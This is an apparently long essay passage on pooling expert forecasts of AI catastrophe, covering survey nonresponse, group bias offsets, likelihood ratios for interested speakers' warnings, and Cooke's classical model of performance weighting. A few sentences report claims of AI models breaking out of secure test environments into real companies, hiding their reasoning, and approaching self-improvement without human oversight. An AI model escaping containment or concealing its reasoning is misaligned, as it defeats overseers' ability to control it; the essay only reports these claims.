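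Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. If people with Dietterich's views tend to refuse, giving more weight to the professors who replied will not make up for those who didn't.

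Müller and Bostrom received a similar refusal from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called their questionnaire biased and a waste of time. They then emailed 28 people who had not replied, pressing them to answer, and three did. These answers gave them no reason to think that non-respondents expected human-level machines later than respondents did. Müller and Bostrom admit that three people are too few to settle anything, and they reported this comparison only for dates, not for the risk of catastrophe.

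Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, defends its sample in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have based their decision to reply on their views about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so the questions about risk drove few people away. Only 10.3% said that they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many committed safety researchers the sample could contain. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

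The vague invitation doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because he had seen the questions. However, AI Impacts reports that only about 15% of people who open the survey leave without answering anything. With 2,778 respondents, that is about 490 people. If all of them would have given a probability of zero, the median would move to what is now the 41st percentile of the answers. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile is still 5%, so even in this extreme case the median would probably not fall far.

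Most of the people who didn't take part never opened the survey, and less is known about them. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons, and two of the twelve who replied mentioned the harm they thought such research might do. On this thin evidence, AI Impacts suggests that such objections might account for 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks even that unlikely. If that figure is right, the objectors are 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble respondents, the median stays at 5% and the mean falls from 16.2% to 14.8%. Non-respondents would have to differ from respondents much more than this to bring the median well below 5%. They may, and they outnumber respondents by more than five to one.

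Industry researchers were underrepresented in the survey by Grace and colleagues, but giving them more weight would not change its median probability of an extremely bad outcome. That median was 5% in both industry and academia, and any mixture of two groups with the same median has that median too. Comparing samples of people who had and hadn't replied, Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who had. *Skilled and Mobile*, a 2021 survey about immigration, found a similar lean towards academics and described it as common in surveys of AI talent. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average, which fits Margaret Mitchell's suspicion that surveys like this attract junior people. Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally answer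 strangers who ask her to do more work.

The survey's 5% is therefore probably close to what published AI researchers would have answered in 2023. It could still be far from the truth if those researchers share a bias.

### Estimating a group's offset

An organiser who suspects a shared bias would like to measure it and subtract it. Once the personal errors have averaged out, the offset model leaves one equation for each group:

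group's average log-odds = true log-odds + group's offset

In the six-person panel, the average log-odds are −1.79 for the safety researchers, −3.42 for the engineers and −5.87 for the generalists. These averages give three equations with four unknowns, which are the true log-odds and an offset for each group. Any value for the true log-odds fits the answers if each group's offset is its average minus that value. Adding another group would not help, because it would add another unknown offset along with the equation.

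The answers determine only the differences between the offsets. The safety researchers' offset must be 4.07 higher than the generalists', which makes the safety researchers' odds almost 60 times as high. To estimate the danger, the organiser has to assume something about at least one offset.

| Assumption | True probability | Safety offset | Company offset | Generalist offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
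| Safety researchers are unbiased | 14% | 0 | −1.63 | −4.07 |
| Company engineers are unbiased | 3.2% | +1.63 | 0 | −2.45 |
| Generalists are unbiased | 0.28% | +4.07 | +2.45 | 0 |
| The offsets cancel out | 2.4% | +1.90 | +0.27 | −2.17 |

The highest estimate is about fifty times the lowest, and nothing in the six answers favours one row over another. Assuming that the offsets cancel gives 2.4%, the same estimate the organiser got by averaging the log-odds before any correction. This assumption looks fair because it doesn't require the organiser to call any particular group biased, but the result depends on how the organiser defines the groups. If the safety researchers and the engineers become one group of "AI experts", and its offset cancels out the generalists', the estimate falls to 1.4% although nobody has changed their answer.

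Bayesian statisticians have a more flexible way of making such assumptions. In the 1970s Peter Morris proposed that a decision-maker should treat an expert's stated probability as data, like a reading from an instrument that may be badly adjusted. The decision-maker describes how far each expert might be off and in which direction, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the quantity in question. Robert Winkler, Dennis Lindley and Robert Clemen developed the idea, and *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) reviews it alongside other pooling methods for analysts who have little hard data.

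Suppose the organiser has no prior opinion about the danger and thinks each group's offset has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. The best estimate is again 2.4%, but the organiser should be 95% sure only that the true figure lies between about 0.3% and 19%. Recruiting ten thousand more respondents from the same groups would not narrow that range. If the organiser trusts the generalists more and gives their offset a standard deviation of 1, the estimate falls to 0.8%. If the organiser gives the safety researchers' offset a standard deviation of 1 instead, the estimate rises to 6.1%.

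The Bayesian method is an improvement because it makes the organiser's assumptions explicit and produces a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. It doesn't determine which assumption is right. Pooling methods that estimate experts' biases do so by testing the experts on questions with known answers.

### How much an interested party's warning is worth

Sometimes the evidence consists of people's statements instead of their probabilities. A safety researcher publishes a warning, or a company executive says that everything is under control. Bayes' rule applies here too, in a form that uses odds:

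odds after the statement = odds before × (probability of the statement if the danger is real ÷ probability of the statement if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A person with a strong interest in warning people will probably do so whether or not the danger is real, so the ratio is close to 1 and the warning provides almost no evidence. The table starts from a 10% belief in the danger and uses invented probabilities for three speakers.

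| Speaker | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns selectively | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 5.8% |
| Warns readily | 0.9 | 0.7 | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Warns rarely, at personal cost | 0.2 | 0.02 | 53% | 8.3% |

The ready speaker's warning raises belief in the danger by only 2.5 percentage points. But if the same person looked at a new AI system and gave no warning, belief in the danger would fall by almost two-thirds. It therefore makes sense to discount what interested speakers say only when it favors their interest, rather than discounting everything they say. For the same reason, a company's admission that its products are unsafe could be strong evidence, even though its assurance that they are safe is weak evidence.

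In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who has to choose between two experts but can't follow their technical dispute. The layperson can look at how each handles the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, and their credentials, interests and track records. Goldman argues that if there is excellent evidence of bias in one expert and none in the other, and nothing else separates them, the layperson is justified in trusting the unbiased one more. Interests can distort sincere opinions as well as lead experts to lie.

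Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. That gap alone doesn't show how much to discount company research, because companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising, which would produce a gap even if every researcher were scrupulous. At least in medicine, later trials and patients' results can show how much of the gap was bias.

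Goldman's rule works best when only one side has an interest. In the dispute about AI danger, safety researchers, company staff and forecasters all have reasons to lean one way or another. Goldman accepts that such cases are common but would still let the layperson use a clear difference between the experts' interests. A shareholding, for example, is easy to see and to compare with a salary. Goldman thinks a bias across a whole field matters more and is harder for an outsider to detect, as when researchers competing for funds habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence. Critics accuse AI safety research of this, but much the same could be true of a research community that depends on AI companies for grants.

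### Statements against interest

A warning from someone who loses by giving it should have a high likelihood ratio, as in the table's last row. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported what look like many such warnings. More than two dozen sources described a debate in which many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits before safety. Staff at AI companies generally gain when their employers grow, so these statements run against their financial interest.

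The number of sources is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 1% of staff would be alarmed enough to talk to a reporter even if the models were perfectly safe, a company with 5,000 employees would have 50 such people, and a determined journalist could find two dozen of them. The share of employees who are worried would be much better evidence, but "many" doesn't specify it. The sources were also anonymous, so they risked less than someone speaking under their own name.

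Goldman has a more precise argument against simply counting how many experts agree. Suppose a first warning has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises belief in the danger from 10% to 36%. A second, independent warning with the same ratio would raise it to 74%. If the second person always repeats what the first says, their warning is equally probable whether or not the danger is real, and belief stays at 36%. Goldman shows that even a person who agrees with the first speaker only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Colleagues who have lunch together and read the same internal reports fall between full independence and pure repetition. If the second employee would repeat a true warning with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.6, belief rises to 43%.

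Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than talking to a reporter. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Marks also said that more senior employees are more concerned. If true, this is striking, because senior staff probably hold more shares and know more about the strongest models. But it is one person's impression of colleagues, and people who resign over safety are likely to be among the most worried to begin with.

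Warnings from the companies themselves are harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes an Anthropic paper arguing that AI is approaching the point of improving itself without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic also disclosed in the paper that its model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code recently merged into its codebase. An investor could read that as a danger or as a reason to buy shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for binding regulation, which could cost Anthropic money but could also hurt smaller rivals more. An organiser who can't tell whether a warning hurts the company overall has no reason to give it the high ratio that a real sacrifice would get.

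### The speaker and the claim

Many people object to all discounting of this kind because it attacks the speaker without addressing the claim. A proof by a mathematician who took a bribe is still a proof, and a safety researcher's argument that advanced AI will resist being switched off is no weaker because a charity pays the researcher's salary. The objection is right about anything listeners can check. Anyone can investigate some of the evidence in the current debate, regardless of who cites it. For example, Marks pointed to AI models that had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies, and one such incident was an attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure.

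The objection fails where listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Goldman separates statements whose truth a layperson can assess from "esoteric" ones, which only experts can assess. When a researcher says that an unreleased model hides its reasoning, an outsider has little to go on except the researcher's access, competence and honesty, and the researcher's interests are relevant to judging that honesty. A probability of extinction is an extreme case, because the forecaster can list reasons for giving 10%, but listeners can't see how those reasons led to that number.

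Using a likelihood ratio also avoids the fallacy that worries the objectors, because complete distrust means a ratio of 1, which returns listeners to their prior belief and doesn't make the claim false. The result then depends heavily on the prior. The selective speaker's warning raises belief to 36% from a prior of 10%, but only to 4.8% from a prior of 1%. The organiser's choice of prior may also be influenced by their own field, employer and incentives.

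The ratios in the table were also assumptions. Estimating one would require knowing how often safety researchers or engineers warn about dangers that turn out to be real, and how often they warn about dangers that don't. Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence about experts, and gives the example of a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess the prediction today, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. Laypeople can never check a forecast of extinction this way, so they would have to judge the forecasters by their answers to other questions.

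## Cooke's classical model: weights earned on questions with known answers

In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", a formal way of judging experts by their answers to other questions. Organisers ask a panel the questions they care about along with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will but the experts don't. When the organisers pool the panel's answers, they give more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions, which is called performance weighting. More than a hundred panels have used the model, according to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), and in 2017 the US National Academies recommended it for estimating the social cost of carbon.

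Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. Colson and Cooke warn against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because specialists answer them no better than other people, and the answers don't predict how specialists will perform in their field. Better seeds come from unpublished data or reports that are about to appear. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which the 48 experts on a food poisoning panel were told that inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016. They had to estimate how many contained salmonella, and the answer was 200.

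### Counting where the truth falls

For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers, called quantiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in 20 seed questions.

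Experts can also miss through bad luck, so organisers have to judge how many misses luck could plausibly explain. Colson and Cooke give a simple example. On ten questions, a good expert should expect the truth to fall outside their 5% to 95% range once. The chance of three or more misses is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%.

The classical model uses all four intervals. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, compares the observed share of answers in each interval, s, with the expected share, p:

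relative information = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p)

This is zero if the shares match and grows as they move apart. Organisers multiply it by 2N, where N is the number of seeds. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Organisers use that distribution to find the chance that luck alone would produce a mismatch at least this large, which Cooke calls the expert's statistical accuracy. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

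Suppose the truth falls in an expert's four intervals 4, 6, 6 and 4 times. The observed shares are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, so the relative information is:

2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.45) = 0.311

Multiplying by 40 gives 12.4, and a good expert would do this badly only about 0.6% of the time. The table compares this expert with four others who answered 20 seed questions.

| Times the truth fell in each interval | Relative information | Test statistic | Statistical accuracy | What went wrong |
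|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.105 | 4.2 | 0.24 | Ranges slightly too wide |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.311 | 12.4 | 0.006 | Ranges much too narrow |
| 0, 4, 12, 4 | 0.288 | 11.5 | 0.009 | Estimates too low |
| 4, 12, 4, 0 | 0.288 | 11.5 | 0.009 | Estimates too high |

Overconfidence lowers the score sharply. The expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 gave ranges that missed the true value eight times, when two misses were expected. The cautious expert, who never missed, still scores 0.24. The last two experts err in opposite directions and get the same score.

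### From scores to weights

An expert could do well on this test with ranges too wide to be useful. The classical model therefore includes a second score, information, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organisers find the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extend it at each end, usually by 10%, to get a background range. They then measure how concentrated an expert's probability is compared with spreading it evenly over that range. The formula is again relative information, with the expert's 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% as s and the share of the background range covered by each interval as p.

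For example, a panel might estimate a company's profit next year. If the panel's lowest quantile is zero and its highest is $100 million, the background range runs from −$10 million to $110 million. An expert who gives quantiles of 0, 50 and 100 (in millions of dollars) scores 0.02 for information. One who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.70, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.31. Halving the width of the expert's range from $40 million to $20 million almost doubles the score, whether or not the range contains the actual profit.

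Organisers average the information scores over the questions and multiply the average by statistical accuracy:

weight = statistical accuracy × information, or zero if statistical accuracy is below the cut-off

Colson and Cooke report that information typically varies by a factor of about three within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. Narrow ranges therefore can't make up for poor accuracy. With a cut-off of 0.05, the expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 gets no weight, however narrow their ranges are.

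Cooke showed that, when there are many seeds, a cut-off makes the score proper, meaning that it rewards honesty. This result doesn't fix the level of the cut-off, so organisers usually try many levels and keep the one at which the pooled estimate scores best on the seeds. Cooke rejects searching directly for the weights that make the pooled estimate score best, because those weights wouldn't reflect how well each expert had performed, and experts could try to game them.

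Finally, the organisers divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The pooled estimate is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 seed questions, such as the weight of fish caught commercially in 2006, and 41 questions whose answers nobody knew. Their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. The least accurate specialist also gave the narrowest ranges, and so had the highest information score. The classical model gave weight to only two of the nine specialists, 65% to one and 35% to the other. The weighted panel's statistical accuracy on the seed questions was 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally. The median answers to the 41 questions were similar either way, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

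A single expert received all the weight in 13 to 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, depending on the version of the weights. If that happened with the invented six-person panel, the pooled estimate of catastrophe would be that one member's figure, which could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 20%.

### Bias with an unknown cause

Seed questions let an organiser weight experts without guessing how much a company engineer's stake affects the engineer's answers. Suppose an engineer underestimates how often AI products fail in use, whether from owning shares, liking the product, or having seen it tested only on easy cases. The true failure counts will keep landing in the upper intervals of the engineer's ranges, and the engineer will get less weight. A safety researcher who overestimates failures because colleagues admire pessimism will lose weight in the same way, so the organiser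 doesn't have to compare their motives.

The weights correct for incentives only if the seed questions involve the same interest as the main question. The "farmers" in Mayraz's experiment had a reason to overestimate wheat prices but none to misjudge the weather. An engineer could be accurate about the price of chips and biased about danger. The reward for honesty also covers only the questions that organisers can grade. An expert who recognises the seeds could answer them carefully and then give a slanted answer on extinction.

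Seeds could also reveal a group's offset, which the organiser can't work out from the panel's answers about catastrophe. The organiser knows the true answers to the seed questions, so a group's average error on them directly estimates its bias on that kind of question. If an engineer's medians are below the truth on 16 of 20 independent seeds, luck is an unlikely explanation, because unbiased medians would be too low on 16 or more only 0.6% of the time. If the other engineers show the same pattern, the organiser could raise all the engineers' estimates.

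The classical model changes how much each expert counts, but it doesn't correct the experts' answers. An expert whose estimates are always 30% too low gets less weight, even though a simple correction would make those estimates very useful. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, avoid the word "calibration" because it makes engineers think that organisers adjust experts' answers as they would adjust an instrument.

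*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains why an offset is also hard to estimate. The usual test assumes that the seeds are independent, but they often share a cause. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in 2016. If that year was unexpectedly violent across the world, even excellent experts would have given medians that were mostly too low. With only one set of outcomes, an organiser can't fully separate a bias that the experts share from a surprise that affected them all. Calleo's main estimate is that the 21 seeds carried as much information as about 11 independent ones.

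In Calleo's simulations, related seed questions made well-calibrated experts look poorly calibrated. With 30 strongly related seeds, 39% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have, and with 100 seeds the figure was 68%. Calleo's corrections removed most of these wrongly low scores, but they also made it harder to detect experts who really were biased. Questions about AI progress over the same year would probably be related in this way, and a year of unexpectedly fast progress would make every cautious forecaster look biased. The organiser could still trust the difference between two groups' errors, but that difference is already visible in their answers.

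### How well the weights have worked

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. They scored the pooled estimates on the seed questions by multiplying statistical accuracy by information. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies, and in 44 of 45 older ones. *Expert Elicitation* gives 31 of 33 for the newer studies because it uses a version of the method in which an expert's weight changes from question to question.

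*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) rightly objects that these comparisons favour Cooke's method, because they score the pooled estimates with the same formula that set the weights, on the same seed questions.

Of the 320 experts who answered all their seed questions in the 33 studies, only 87, or 27%, had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, although all were established specialists. Some may have failed because their seed questions were related. In the 45 published studies that Calleo rescored, 75% of experts fell below 0.05 on the usual test, and 53% did when the seeds were treated as carrying half as much information as that test assumes.

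Organisers want to know whether weights set on seeds improve the answers to the main questions, but they can rarely check. Researchers later learned the true answers in only two of the 45 older studies and none of the 33 newer ones. They rely instead on cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seeds and testing them on the rest. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seeds and averaged the results over every possible choice of that 80%. A study with ten seeds, for example, has 45 ways to choose eight of them.

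Performance weights beat equal weights on this test in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. They typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the seeds that set the weights, but only about 1.4 times as high on the held-out seeds. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42.

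The advantage came from narrower ranges. On held-out seed questions, the performance-weighted estimates had roughly twice the information of the equally weighted ones but lower statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 across the 49 studies compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss, since a perfect expert would average 0.5. But an official who wants to know how bad things could get might reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

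Performance weights also improved single best guesses, but by less than the headline figure suggests. Cooke and colleagues used the average of the experts' medians as their baseline, because most people combine expert opinions that way. By their measure, the median of the performance-weighted distribution was 65% closer to the truth than the baseline, and the median of the equally weighted distribution was 46% closer. The equally weighted median's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted median's (1.65 / 1.46 ≈ 1.13). Most of the improvement over the baseline came from asking experts for ranges and pooling the full distributions.

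The weights can be unstable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of the seeds to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 cases, and seven of those eight received no weight in some cases and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general and not the particular weights a study produces.

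### Critics and replies

Robert Clemen first asked how the classical model performs on questions that didn't set the weights. In 2008 he left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) used the same approach on a larger set of studies and found that performance weights no longer clearly beat equal weights. They questioned whether seed questions were worth the effort. Both ways of pooling did beat relying on the best expert alone, which supports asking several people.

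Cooke replies that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, and gives the example of a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If the tester leaves out one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the pooled estimate gives tails only a 32% chance. If the tester leaves out a head, heads gets only 32%. Over all ten tosses, the pooled estimate looks about a hundred times worse than it should.

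The bias is real, but it is largest in an exact tie. With seven heads and three tails, the first expert has almost all the weight whichever toss is left out, and the same calculation makes the pooled estimate look only 8% worse. It is hard to know how much of the critics' result the bias explains. Colson and Cooke add that Lin and Cheng's figures differ substantially from published ones, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software.

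Equal weighting makes the most sense if the differences between experts are mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this in 49 panels by shuffling the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts whose answers came from different people. If luck explained the differences, real panels would look like shuffled ones. But in 20 panels, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce this in two or three panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could be the whole explanation in about a fifth of the panels. Skill therefore seems to carry over from one seed question to another within the same field, at least during a single session.

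A simpler version of the method worked better in Calleo's simulations, which use a different score. The simulations had eight invented experts, 20 seed questions and 40 new questions. Weights with no cut-off reduced the error on the new questions by about 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights with the usual optimised cut-off went almost entirely to one or two experts and reduced the error little or not at all.

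In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues added Cooke's weights to the IDEA protocol, in which experts investigate a question, make a private estimate, discuss everyone's estimates, and then make a second private estimate, which the organisers combine. They used 58 experts' answers to 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find. They found that performance weights could improve the pooled answers, but that organisers can't count on an improvement in advance. They see the main benefit in the test itself, which lets organisers show which way of pooling works best on the seed questions, and that may be equal weights.

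Cooke co-wrote the most favourable studies and has an obvious interest in the result. He has also published the data so that others can check his claims, and Calleo's corrected scores are one such check. The evidence supports the conclusion that performance weights usually do somewhat better than equal weights on questions much like the seeds.

### Ratings by colleagues and citation counts

Seed questions take a lot of work, and other signs of expertise are easier to gather. Organisers could ask panel members to rate one another, or give more weight to the most-cited members. Both ideas sound reasonable for AI, where a few famous researchers already get most of the attention.

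The evidence for either is poor. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review reports that in six expert panels studied by Burgman and colleagues (2011), experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance on test questions. Aspinall and Cooke (2013) also found that experts' rankings of their colleagues poorly matched measured performance. In 2008, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang tried weights based on citations, and some of the resulting pooled estimates had "unacceptably low" statistical accuracy.

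These studies cover few panels, and Cooke was involved in two of them. But the Great Barrier Reef study had a similar result. Some individuals did better than their group's pooled answer, but no one could have identified them in advance from their credentials or demographic data. Ratings by colleagues would also correct poorly for positional bias, since people probably think better of colleagues who share their views. If most of a panel came from one field, their ratings could build the field's shared bias into the weights.

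### One event has no useful quantiles

The classical model grades ranges for measurable quantities, such as tonnes of fish or numbers of attacks, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. An organiser could code it as 1 or 0 and ask for the three quantiles, but the answers would be almost useless. The 95% quantile is the lowest value that the truth has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. All three quantiles are therefore 0 for anyone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance or less, and they are 0, 0 and 1 for anyone between 5% and 50%. On the six-person panel, both safety researchers would give 0, 0 and 1, while the engineers and the generalists would all give 0, 0 and 0. The answers would not distinguish an estimate of 0.2% from one of 5%.

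Asking experts about a quantity, such as the number of people AI will have killed by 2100, reveals little about the probability they give to extinction. An expert whose 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are zero, 10,000 and 5 million could think extinction has a 1% chance or a 0.01% chance, since either fits within the top 5% of the distribution. The standard method spreads that 5% evenly, or evenly on a logarithmic scale, between the 95% quantile and the end of the background range. The pooled probability of extinction would then depend mostly on how the organisers chose to fill in the range. They could also ask for a 99.9% quantile, but the true value should exceed it only once in a thousand questions. Checking it would take thousands of seed questions, whose answers are known, and most studies have about ten.

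An organiser could instead apply the weights from the seeds to the panel members' probabilities of catastrophe. If the weights of 65% and 35% from the Great Lakes study went to the engineer who said 5% and the generalist who said 0.4%, the pooled estimate would be 3.4%. If the 65% went to the more worried safety researcher instead of the engineer, the pooled estimate would be 13%. But this method assumes that people who are good at giving ranges for quantities are also good at giving probabilities for a single unprecedented event. None of the validation studies tested that. It also assumes that there are seeds close enough to AI catastrophe for skill to carry over, which is uncertain.

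Grading probabilities directly would suit the target better. Organisers can ask about many yes-or-no events and average the Brier scores, though Hemming and colleagues note that nobody has developed the Brier score into a formal weighting scheme. Cooke argues strongly against adding up scores for single events. An expert who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same Brier score for heads as for tails. After 100 tosses, the total is the same whether the coin landed heads 50 times or 100 times, so it can't show whether the expert was right.

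The argument is correct about one expert's total score, but it is a weaker objection to comparing experts, which is what weights require. After 100 heads, an expert who had given heads a 90% chance would average 0.01, and one who had said 50% would average 0.25. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the first would average 0.41 and the second would still average 0.25. The scores would rank the two correctly in both cases.

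Some questions may be beyond any version of the method. Colson and Cooke say the ideal target is something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as a new substance's toxicity to humans, which experts can infer from its effects on other organisms. They cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. Extinction from AI depends partly on how companies and governments behave, and no one has related measurements from earlier cases.

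Even for suitable questions, Cooke and colleagues recommend interviews or supervised group sessions and discourage sending questionnaires to many experts in the hope that enough will reply. Most of the surveys that supply estimates of AI danger were questionnaires of this kind, so adding a few seed questions would not be enough to turn them into classical-model studies.

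## Whether accuracy on near-term AI questions can set the weights for catastrophe

Performance weighting assumes that people who do well on seed questions will also do better on the question the organisers care about. Cooke and his critics tested this only on held-out seeds, which closely resembled the seeds that set the weights. For AI catastrophe, skill would have to carry over much further, from forecasting AI test scores a year ahead to forecasting whether humanity survives to 2100. The XPT offers a partial test, because in 2022 its 169 participants forecast both kinds of outcome, and some of the short-term outcomes are now known.

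### The resolved questions from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how participants did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

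On AI the two groups did differ. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
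| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by much more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four scores rose because language models improved faster than people expected. If that counts as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

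The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps AI experts knew something that the superforecasters didn't. Or perhaps specialists generally expect too much of the technology they study, and AI happened to move fast enough to hide this. Six outcomes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

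Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

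The success of these rules is a problem for performance weighting. If an organiser added the no-change rule to a panel as an extra member, it would outscore most of the people on questions like these and get a large weight, and its probability of human extinction would be zero. When most seed questions are about dramatic events that don't happen, performance weighting favours anyone who habitually answers "no", including people who don't know why such events are rare.

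### The near-zero correlation

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A simple identity gives the consequence for weights:

weighted average − simple average = covariance of weights and estimates ÷ average weight

If accuracy is unrelated to people's estimates of catastrophe, the covariance is close to zero in a large group, and weighting people by accuracy barely changes the pooled estimate. In a small group, the covariance can be large by chance. For example, doubling the weight of three randomly chosen members of the six-person panel could move the average from 6.3% to as low as 4.5% or as high as 8.1%.

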